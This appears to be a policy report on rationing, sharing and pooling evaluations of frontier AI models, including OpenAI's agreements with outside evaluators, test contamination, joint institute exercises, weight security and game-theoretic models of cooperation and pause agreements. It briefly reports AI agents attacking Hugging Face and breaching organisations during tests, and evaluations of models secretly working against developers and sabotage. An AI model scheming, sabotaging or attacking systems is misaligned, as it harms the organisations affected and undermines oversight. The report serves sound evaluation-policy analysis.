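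Small changes in testing capacity and demand can greatly increase the time it takes to get a model tested. Suppose a team can complete one evaluation a week and receives 0.5 models a week, so that the mean time from a model's arrival to the end of its evaluation is 2 weeks. If a crisis cuts capacity to 0.8 evaluations a week and raises arrivals to 0.75 models a week, the mean eventually rises to 1/(0.8 − 0.75) = 20 weeks.

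A team takes longer to recover from a complete halt in testing if it was already busy. Suppose a team can test one model a week and testing stops for six weeks. If 0.5 models arrive each week, 3 accumulate during the halt. After the restart, the team reduces the backlog by 0.5 a week, so it needs another six weeks to catch up. If 0.9 models arrive each week, 5.4 accumulate and the team reduces the backlog by only 0.1 a week, so it needs 54 weeks.

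### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The fullest account of the terms is thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

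| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
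| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, software trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own tests. OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not agreed on its scope.

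Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more specific. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, but not what it was.

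OpenAI provides the tools and compute for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. It is less clear whether OpenAI also pays them fees. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, outside testers could receive money or subsidised compute under OpenAI's earlier terms, and payment never depended on the results. In the past, METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but no payment for evaluations. Even when payment doesn't depend on the results, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to avoid offending the developer. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

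In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to report.

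OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Some critics have disputes with the company. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who later criticised the agreements, and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing it. But OpenAI's and Apollo's own announcements describe the main restrictions, so readers can check them without relying on the critics.

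The four evaluators can still see training records and unreleased checkpoints that an ordinary outside tester would not. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

The agreements also ration testing, because people working inside OpenAI cannot test another company's models at the same time. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there, or about 17 weeks. Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks, and it may return for about eight more in early 2027. OpenAI and the evaluators decided this between themselves, and no public body considered whether the teams would have reduced more risk at another developer.

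### Choosing which models to test

An allocator could start with the most dangerous models, using developers' existing risk categories to help identify them. A model reaches the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This approach would have put GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI rated Sol one level lower, at High, but said during preliminary tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical.

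These ratings come from the developer's own tests, so the allocator cannot simply accept them. If testing delays a release, a developer has a reason to understate the danger.

The best order for testing models depends on how long each test takes as well as how dangerous each model is. Suppose model A causes 10 units of expected harm each week until its test ends, and the test takes three weeks. Model B causes 6 units a week, and its test takes one week. If the team tests A first, A causes 30 units over three weeks and B causes 24 over four, for a total of 54. If it tests B first, B causes 6 units over one week and A causes 40 over four, for a total of 46. To minimise harm, the allocator should divide each model's weekly harm by the length of its test and start with the highest result.

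Testing models in order of planned release date avoids having to estimate how dangerous each one is. If the dates are fixed and honestly reported, this order also keeps the longest delay past a planned release as short as possible. In practice, developers choose the dates, so a company could get an early test by announcing an early release, while a more cautious competitor kept losing its place.

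Release dates can also make tests too short. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR thought more effort would probably have revealed better performance, so its results may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Evaluators can also divide the work by skill. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests for deception and sabotage on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark. METR specialises in what models can do autonomously, and AISI has cyber ranges that took months to build. A cyber team would waste time developing its own tests for deception. But dividing the work means that each model needs several evaluators, and testing ends only when the slowest one finishes. If the only team with a particular skill has to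 stop, no other team can quickly take over.

The strictest rule is to delay each model's release until a team has tested it. This ensures that every released model is tested, but developers and their customers must wait when there are too few teams. With 0.9 models arriving each week and one team, the average delay would be 10 weeks. A second team working from the same list would reduce it to about 1.3 weeks. Developers that lost large sums during a delay would therefore have a strong reason to pay for more evaluators. A government could collect the money from all developers and choose the teams itself, so that no company could select its own evaluators.

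Delaying every release would be excessive, because many new models are only slightly better than their predecessors. A more practical rule would be to give each model a short screening test and hold back only those that show dangerous capabilities.

Holding back a release also doesn't reduce the danger from a model that its developer already uses internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models breached the three organisations in the same way. To reduce this danger, evaluators have to examine models during training and internal use, as Apollo and METR are now doing at OpenAI, but each assessment leaves evaluators less time for models awaiting release.

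## What changes when models, tests and results can be copied

An evaluation team working inside one company cannot test another company's model at the same time. But any number of governments can use the team's report, along with copies of the model's weights, the testing software, the test questions and the details of any flaws the team found. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer called technology a "non-rival, partially excludable good". By his definitions, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and the law.

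Most of the cost of a non-rival good is in making the first one. If sellers competed until the price fell to the cost of a copy, none of them could recover that first cost, so Romer concluded that ordinary price competition cannot support such goods. For example, on the assumptions used earlier, AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, cost about $440,000 to build, while a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If AISI lent the network to other governments for the price of a run, it would never recover the building cost. Five governments could agree to split that cost at $88,000 each, but any of them could save the money by waiting for the others to build the network.

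Copying ends only the shortage of the thing copied. A government with a copy still needs chips to run it, people who understand it and, often, permission to use it.

### What a copy still needs

| Resource | Cost of a copy | What the recipient still needs | Value lost by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Minutes on a fast connection | Chips to run the model, and engineers | Control over who uses the model and how |
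| Evaluation software | Almost nothing | Chips for each test, and staff to adapt the software | Little, though testers' methods become more alike |
| Test questions | Almost nothing | Chips for each test, and specialists to interpret it | Accuracy, once models train on the questions |
| Test results | Almost nothing | Staff and some chips to check them | Secrecy about a model's abilities and weaknesses |
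| Discovered vulnerabilities | Almost nothing | Engineers to confirm and fix them | Secrecy, while systems remain unrepaired |

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in about 13 minutes. The recipient then needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, and more to serve many users.

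UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of running several models on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the open-weight models, it cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress of the four. Anyone who downloads the open-weight models can run them without permission but still has to pay for the chips.

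Reading a test result takes no compute. A government that shares a result also keeps it, whereas a central bank that lends currency through a swap line gives up the money until it is repaid. The main risk of sharing is what other readers might do with the information. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests: public disclosure, disclosure to trusted experts, and no outside disclosure. Information would go to a wider group only when there was high confidence that sharing it would not spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to such knowledge.

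*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for Canada's industry department (ISED), starts from the opposite position and recommends as much transparency as possible, except for dangerous details. The positions differ partly because the Canadian advice covers all kinds of tests, and biology is among the most dangerous subjects. But developers also have a commercial interest in keeping unfavourable results private, so a government should not let them choose the level of disclosure.

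The timing of disclosure needs the most care for vulnerabilities. A program's maintainer needs a description of a flaw to fix it, but an attacker can use the same description. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, telling 1,000 users before a fix exists creates a 63% chance of a leak, compared with 0.1% for telling only the maintainer. Some governments have a reason to share nothing, because an intelligence agency that wanted to exploit the flaw could no longer do so once the maintainer fixed it. For methods of defeating a model's safeguards, ISED suggests sending the details securely to the developer or to government institutes and withholding them from the public.

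### Secret questions and shared software

Public test questions may end up in the data that developers use to train later models, which can then reproduce the answers from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a certain kind of problem but has memorized the answers to half of a 100-question test. It would get those 50 right and solve 20 of the other 50, scoring 70%. A government that trusted this score would overestimate the model's ability.

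The same model would score about 40% on questions the testers had kept secret, and the gap would reveal the contamination. ISED recommends keeping a large proportion of the questions secret, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. The secret set also has to be large enough to detect the gap. In ISED's example, a score of 83 out of 100 is consistent with a true ability from 74% to 89%. A secret set of 100 questions would therefore expose a gap of 30 points but could easily miss one of 5.

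Test questions can leak even if nobody publishes them. When testers use a developer's servers, the developer receives every question they send. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing must protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. If five governments pool a secret test, any of them could also leak it.

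AISI's Inspect reduces this problem by separating the testing program from the questions. Inspect is free software that sends tasks to a model, gives the model any tools it needs, records what it does and scores the outcome. An institute can share its Inspect code and keep its questions private. Two institutes can compare results without showing each other their questions if they load different questions of similar difficulty into the same program. Training a model on the program's code doesn't teach it the answers.

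This protection does not extend to the many public tests that come with Inspect and with Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to consider the risk of contamination before choosing a test. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members come from nine countries and the European Union. It also advises comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, so even a well-equipped institute with free software needs skilled staff.

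### One test or several

Suppose five governments want to know whether a new model has a certain dangerous flaw, and a full test takes 1,000 accelerator-hours. If each runs its own test, they use 5,000 hours. If one government runs the test and the other four spend 100 hours each checking its work, they use

1,000 + 4 × 100 = 1,400 hours.

Saving staff time may matter more than saving compute, since evaluators are often scarcer than chips. If a full test takes 4 evaluator-weeks and a check takes half a week, replacing five full tests with one full test and four checks cuts the total from 20 evaluator-weeks to 6.

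But a single test may miss the flaw. If each test finds it with probability 0.6, three independent tests find it with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%.

The table assumes that checks confirm the quality of the work but find no flaws that the full tests missed. The last column also assumes that the teams' methods are so similar that for half of all flaws, either every team finds the flaw or none does.

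| Plan for five governments | Accelerator-hours | Chance of finding the flaw, independent methods | Chance of finding the flaw, partly shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full test, four checks | 1,400 | 60% | 60% |
| Two full tests, three checks | 2,300 | 84% | 72% |
| Three full tests, two checks | 3,200 | 94% | 77% |
| Five full tests | 5,000 | 99% | 79% |

Going from one full test to three takes another 1,800 hours. It raises the chance of finding a flaw by 34 percentage points if the methods are independent but only 17 if they are partly shared. If the methods were identical and always gave the same result, repetition would add nothing, and the governments could pool their testing without losing any accuracy. A second test is therefore worthwhile mainly when a team with different methods can run it. Repetition also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. If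 each test wrongly reports a flaw 5% of the time, at least one of three independent tests does so 14% of the time.

Pooling takes more hours when governments distrust each other's results. If two of the four governments refuse to rely on the first result and run full tests instead, the total rises from 1,400 hours to 3,200. The extra hours are worthwhile if the tests use independent methods and the governments share their findings, because the chance of finding the flaw rises to 94%. If the governments keep their findings secret, each one relies on a single test and has only a 60% chance of learning about the flaw, despite the extra 1,800 hours.

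Governments have some grounds for distrust. NIST wrote in February 2026 that its testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. That is a normal aim for a government body, but its partners may want to check results that favour American developers. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that it is in the British and American institutes' interest to share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. According to AISI, the network's members had not settled how much evaluators should share when they met in December 2025.

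A good check also needs access to the first team's records, which often reveal the test questions. ISED suggests that evaluators who cannot release a dataset should explain how they created and validated it, perhaps with artificial examples. This protects the questions but would make it harder for another government to detect scoring mistakes.

### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The network has held three joint testing exercises, which show how often such mistakes occur. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, organised the first in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model they could run without Meta's help.

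On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute initially recorded a score of 89.9% for the model and the US institute recorded 96.4%. By comparing their code and records, the institutes traced the difference to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. Repeating the test would only have confirmed that the scores differed. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

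The institutes also got different scores for the model's reading comprehension, this time because they had deliberately given it different instructions. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. The lower scores show how the model performs with basic instructions, while the highest shows more of what it can do with help. In a crisis, two governments could quote such figures as if they contradicted each other.

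In early 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third took place later that year and dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise's two parts.

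For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in languages their staff knew. This shared scarce skills efficiently, since no single institute is likely to employ enough speakers of Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The larger of the two models acted safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller in about 23%.

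Two other models also acted as judges. They disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A government that copies a pass rate therefore also adopts the testers' definition of safe behaviour.

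For the part on cyberattacks, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on 119 public hacking tasks. The teams started with the same settings, then each varied different ones. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, and making ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. Other institutes could save compute by copying these settings, but only for similar models. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might need higher limits, and GPT-6 Astra's long runs on Zero Energy support this.

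Some of the shared tasks contained errors. One gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, at least some of them apparently because the test environment could not reach a file on the internet. Any institute that copied these tasks unchanged would probably have underestimated the models in the same way, however many times it ran them.

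The report's detailed results show that more randomness in the models' answers made Model E perform worse and had little effect on Model F, but its summary swaps the two models. An institute that copied only the summary might choose the wrong settings for both.

The American institute is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. The other institutes still used its published version of 40 of the hacking tasks, because they could copy the software without its help. But all three exercises focused on methods and used mostly public questions, so they are weak evidence that governments would share results about a restricted model. The network's 2026 guidance leaves out red-teaming and most of the problems specific to testing agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expects future guidance to pay particular attention to agents.

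British and American testers came closer to a pooled emergency test in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two governments' testing institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The model's hosting arrangements prevented the institutes from running all their usual cyber tests, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks. The two governments could easily share the result, but the assessment covered less than it could have because the weights were not yet public.

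### How long a restriction preserves an advantage

A restriction on a model loses much of its effect once another company publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities, because nobody can monitor how people use the open-weight model or stop them from removing its safeguards. The restriction can therefore keep those abilities scarce for, at most, roughly the time between the two models' releases.

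UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, was 4 months behind closed models on short cyber tasks and nearly 7 months behind on long simulated attacks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Across many kinds of task, Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026.

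| Estimate | Abilities measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |

The general estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that ratio applied fully to Epoch AI's figure, the true lag would be nearly 8 months. Contamination is one possible explanation. Another is that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and poor hosting can make open models look worse than they are.

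All these figures measure the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which may differ from the time an open model will need to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. This matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

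If open models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months, they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, between August and November. But AISI considered Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and cautioned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. Kimi K3 had clearly not caught up with the leading models by late July. It never managed to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. A lag of more than 4 months therefore seems likely for the most dangerous abilities.

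Delays in access use up part of the lag before open models catch up. If American and British testers examined a model one after the other and took 51 days in total, testing would take up 42% of a 4-month lag or 24% of a 7-month one. A defender that then needed three months to repair its systems would finish about three weeks after open models caught up if the lag were 4 months, or more than two months before they did if it were 7. A government that mainly wants better models than its rivals can benefit from restrictions for longer, because developers keep releasing new restricted models as the abilities of the old ones spread.

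### Copies of weights in allied data centres

An ally that kept a copy of a model's weights in its own data centre could stop depending on the American developer's servers. During the suspension of June 2026, Anthropic could not have cut off an ally that had its own copy. The ally could also keep its test questions and sensitive data from the developer, which would address part of CERT-In's objection to using Mythos.

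The ally would have to supply the compute. NATO reportedly uses up to 300 billion tokens a month, which averages about 116,000 a second. If one chip processed 1,000 tokens a second, NATO would need about 116 chips running constantly, and more for busy periods. Many governments could afford that many chips, so security and permission would probably be harder to arrange than compute.

Each additional site gives thieves another target. If each site has a 1% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites is 4.9%. A secure site needs vetted staff, guarded buildings and chips that decrypt the weights only while using them. It can also limit outgoing data. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to send out a terabyte instead of 13 minutes. That limit would still let the model answer about 5,000 users at once, if each received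 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, so the encryption keys need separate protection.

The developer would also lose much of its power to withdraw access or enforce safeguards. If the host could use the weights freely, it could retrain the model to remove its refusals. UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse such protections easily. An agreement could forbid such retraining, but the developer would have difficulty detecting a violation.

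Encryption keys that expire offer a compromise. The developer can end an ally's access by refusing to renew the key, but the ally can use the model until the current key expires. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June 2026. If an ally had held a copy with a 30-day key, and the suspension had begun at a random point in the key's term, the ally would have had a 37% chance of keeping access throughout. With a 60-day key, the chance would have been 68%. A longer key protects the ally better but gives a thief or a dishonest host more time to use the model.

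A developer could also wait some months after a model's release before sending allies a copy. Suppose open-weight models catch up after six months, and each of five allied sites has the same 1% annual risk of theft. The chance that a copy is stolen before open-weight models catch up is about 2.5% if the copies are sent on the first day, but about 0.8% if they are sent after four months, because only two months of the advantage remain. While they waited, the allies could use the new model through the developer's servers. If that access ended suddenly, they could continue much of their defensive work with their copy of an older model.

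## What theories of cooperation and rivalry predict

A government that controls a model's weights can copy them for an ally in minutes if it decides to share them. Scholars of international relations disagree about when governments do this. Neoliberal institutionalists expect states to cooperate when all of them benefit, especially if international institutions help them keep their promises. Structural realists expect states to refuse more often, because a partner may later use its gains against them. Both schools assume what they call anarchy, the absence of a world government that could enforce agreements.

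### Sharing as a repeated exchange

In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane accepted that conflict might be normal in world politics, in which case lasting cooperation would need explaining. He argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments create institutions because these make mutually beneficial agreements easier to reach and keep. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Keohane argued that cooperation and discord depend largely on how far states' interests overlap, how much they care about future dealings, and how many states take part.

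Game theorists usually express this argument with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments have agreed to share compute, and each decides every year whether to keep its promise. A government gets *T* if it uses the other's compute but withholds its own, *R* if both share, *P* if both refuse, and *S* if it shares and gets nothing back. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so in any single year a government gets more by refusing, whatever the other does.

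If the exchange has no fixed end, each government can share for as long as the other does and stop for good after a breach. A cheater then gains *T* − *R* once but loses *R* − *P* in every later year. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. One unit in every later year is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). Sharing therefore lasts if

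(*R* − *P*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* − *R*,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. If a crisis raises *T* to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8 = 0.75, because the cheater gains 6 at once instead of 2 but still loses 2 in each later year.

The weight δ reflects both patience and confidence that the agreement will survive. A government that values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, and gives the agreement an 80% chance of lasting the year, has a δ of 0.76. That is barely enough for it to keep sharing in the crisis. If the crisis also reduced that chance to 70%, δ would fall to about 0.67 and the government would stop sharing.

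Some crises leave the incentive to cheat unchanged. If the emergency also raises the value of mutual sharing that year from 3 to 7, the cheater again gains only 2 and the threshold stays at 0.5. A cyberattack on both countries might have this effect, because each is safer when the other recovers. A chip shortage is more likely to raise only the value of keeping one's own chips.

Sharing is hard to sustain if both governments know when it will end. Both would refuse in the last year, when they have no future benefits to lose, so neither has a reason to share in the year before, and so on back to the start. A government that expects AI to give one country a permanent advantage within a few years is in nearly the same position. Even when both governments give enough weight to future benefits, sharing is possible but not certain, because two governments that expect each other to refuse both do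 best by refusing.

### How institutions change the payoffs

In Keohane's account, institutions give governments information about one another, make agreements easier to reach, and link separate agreements so that breaking one endangers the others. Each of these lowers the threshold in the example, even though the institutions rarely punish cheaters themselves.

| In a crisis with *T* = 9 | Changed payoff | Threshold for δ |
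|---|---|---|
| No institution | None | 0.75 |
| Common procedures save each government 1 unit a year when both share | *R* = 4 | 0.63 |
| A cheater also loses another agreement worth 2 units a year | *P* = −1 | 0.6 |
| Inspectors detect cheating halfway through the year, and the other government stops sharing at once | *T* = (9 + 1)/2 = 5 | 0.5 |

Early detection helps most here because it returns the threshold to its pre-crisis level. A long-term agreement can also raise δ if regular meetings and exercises convince governments that the exchange will continue.

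Institutions matter more as the number of members grows. If one of ten governments secretly keeps chips it agreed to share, the other nine may not know which one did it, and if they all stop sharing, they punish one another as well as the cheater. Axelrod and Keohane also stressed the importance of perceptions. A government that suspends joint tests to repair a leaking test environment may appear to be breaking its promise unless inspectors can confirm the reason.

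These arguments apply more strongly to some of the things governments might share in an AI crisis than to others. A government that lends compute can see within hours whether the borrower is returning the favour, and can withdraw the machines if it is not. Access to a model through its developer's servers works the same way. Handing over the model's weights turns a repeated exchange into a single one, because the lender cannot take back a copy after discovering misuse. The theory therefore predicts that even close allies will grant access through servers more readily than they will hand over weights.

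### Concern about who gains more

Realists see a problem that better detection would not solve. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states have to ask who will gain more from a deal, because the larger gain can become a threat. Joseph Grieco developed the point in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which accused neoliberal institutionalists of misunderstanding the realist view of anarchy. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

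*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap between them.

If a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to the other, the first state's satisfaction is 3 − 2*k*. It accepts when *k* is 1 and refuses when *k* exceeds 1.5, even if it is certain its partner will keep every promise. Grieco expected *k* to be higher towards old enemies than towards allies, and higher for goods with military uses.

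Compensation can solve this problem. If the partner hands over 1 unit, for example by lending evaluators, both gain 4 and *k* no longer matters. It is hard to agree on what each side's gain is worth, though, because a government knows how many chips it is selling but has to guess what a rival will do with them.

Concern about the gap also makes repeated exchange harder, even when mutual sharing would benefit both sides equally. If *S* is 0 in the earlier example, a cheater gets 5 while its partner gets nothing, so a government with *k* = 1 values cheating at 5 + 5 = 10. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78, even without a crisis.

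Taken literally, the formula also implies that states will accept losses to hurt a rival. A state would accept a loss of 1 to make its rival lose 5 whenever *k* exceeds 0.25. Grieco thought states mainly want to prevent others from getting ahead, a more defensive aim that the formula does not distinguish from wanting to hurt them. Export controls on chips fit either aim, since the seller's country gives up revenue to deny a rival something worth more.

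### When relative gains matter

In a 1991 reply to the realists, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when two states dominate. When there are more states, one that trades with a partner falls behind that partner but gets ahead of everyone else, so refusing to trade can leave it worse off.

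A simplified version shows why. Suppose the state offered 3 compares its gain with the average gain of the other states. If the only other state is the partner that gains 5, the average is 5 and the state refuses when *k* exceeds 1.5. If there is also a third, equally important state that gains nothing, the average falls to 2.5. The state then gains more than the average, so it accepts whatever the value of *k*. If the partner instead counts for 80% of the comparison and the third state for 20%, the weighted average is 4 and the state refuses only when *k* exceeds 3.

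Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China had about 90% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in 2025, so AI compute is close to the case of two dominant states. Snidal's reply is therefore weak for chip sales between those two countries. It is stronger for countries such as Japan and Germany, which would both fall further behind the leaders if they refused to cooperate.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains because of their circumstances, not their preferences. Suppose state A cares only about its own total. A deal gives A 3 units and B 5, and B could later use its advantage to take 4 units from A by force. If B would lose 5 units by fighting, it will not attack, so A accepts the deal. If B would lose only 3, it will attack and leave A with 3 − 4 = −1, so A refuses, even though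 it still cares only about its own total.

By this reasoning, governments should be most reluctant to share whatever makes attacks easier. The weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws do this directly. A report that a model deceives its users helps an attacker much less, and a warning that leads to a patch removes a means of attack. Two governments might therefore refuse to share weights but exchange some test results.

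In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Nobody has measured *k* for AI, so a realist could explain any refusal afterwards by saying that *k* must have been high. Realists can make the theory testable only by ranking partners and goods in advance, for instance by predicting that a state is more likely to refuse to share model weights with a rival than test results with an ally.

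### An agreement between two rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies both sets of concerns to two rival countries that promise to pause frontier AI. It extends the model of a single developer's compute by adding a competing country that is six months behind. That lag is close to Epoch AI's estimate, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

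During the pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, but either could secretly resume. In the notation above, Gan sets the payoffs at *T* = 3.2 for an unanswered secret advance, *R* = 2.5 for mutual restraint, *P* = 1.0 for an open race and *S* = 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances. The countries decide only once, so neither has future cooperation to lose by cheating. The risk of detection deters cheating instead, because the other country may find out in time to restart its own research, which turns the secret advance into an open race.

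If the probability of timely detection is *p*, a cheater can expect (1 − *p*)*T* + *pP*. Restraint is at least as good if

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%.

This is the same fraction as in the repeated exchange, except that the chance of detection replaces the weight on the future. A government that doesn't expect a long relationship with its rival can still cooperate if inspections are likely enough to detect violations.

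Inspections have to succeed before the follower catches up. If the follower began a secret programme at the start of the pause, catching up would take 12 months, twice its six-month lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But compute keeps growing while research is paused, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap sooner.

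| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain from restraint before this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Each country pays for monitoring only while the monitoring costs less than the country gains by avoiding a race. The cost reaches the gain at month 18.9, when the follower needs about 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring required would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

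| Change from Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
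| The countries are equal in capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The results suggest that rationing chips could make a pause last longer. If the two countries also agreed to stop adding compute, or if an interruption to chip production in Taiwan forced them to stop, the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink. But inspections would compete with safety testing for staff, since both need people who can interpret training records.

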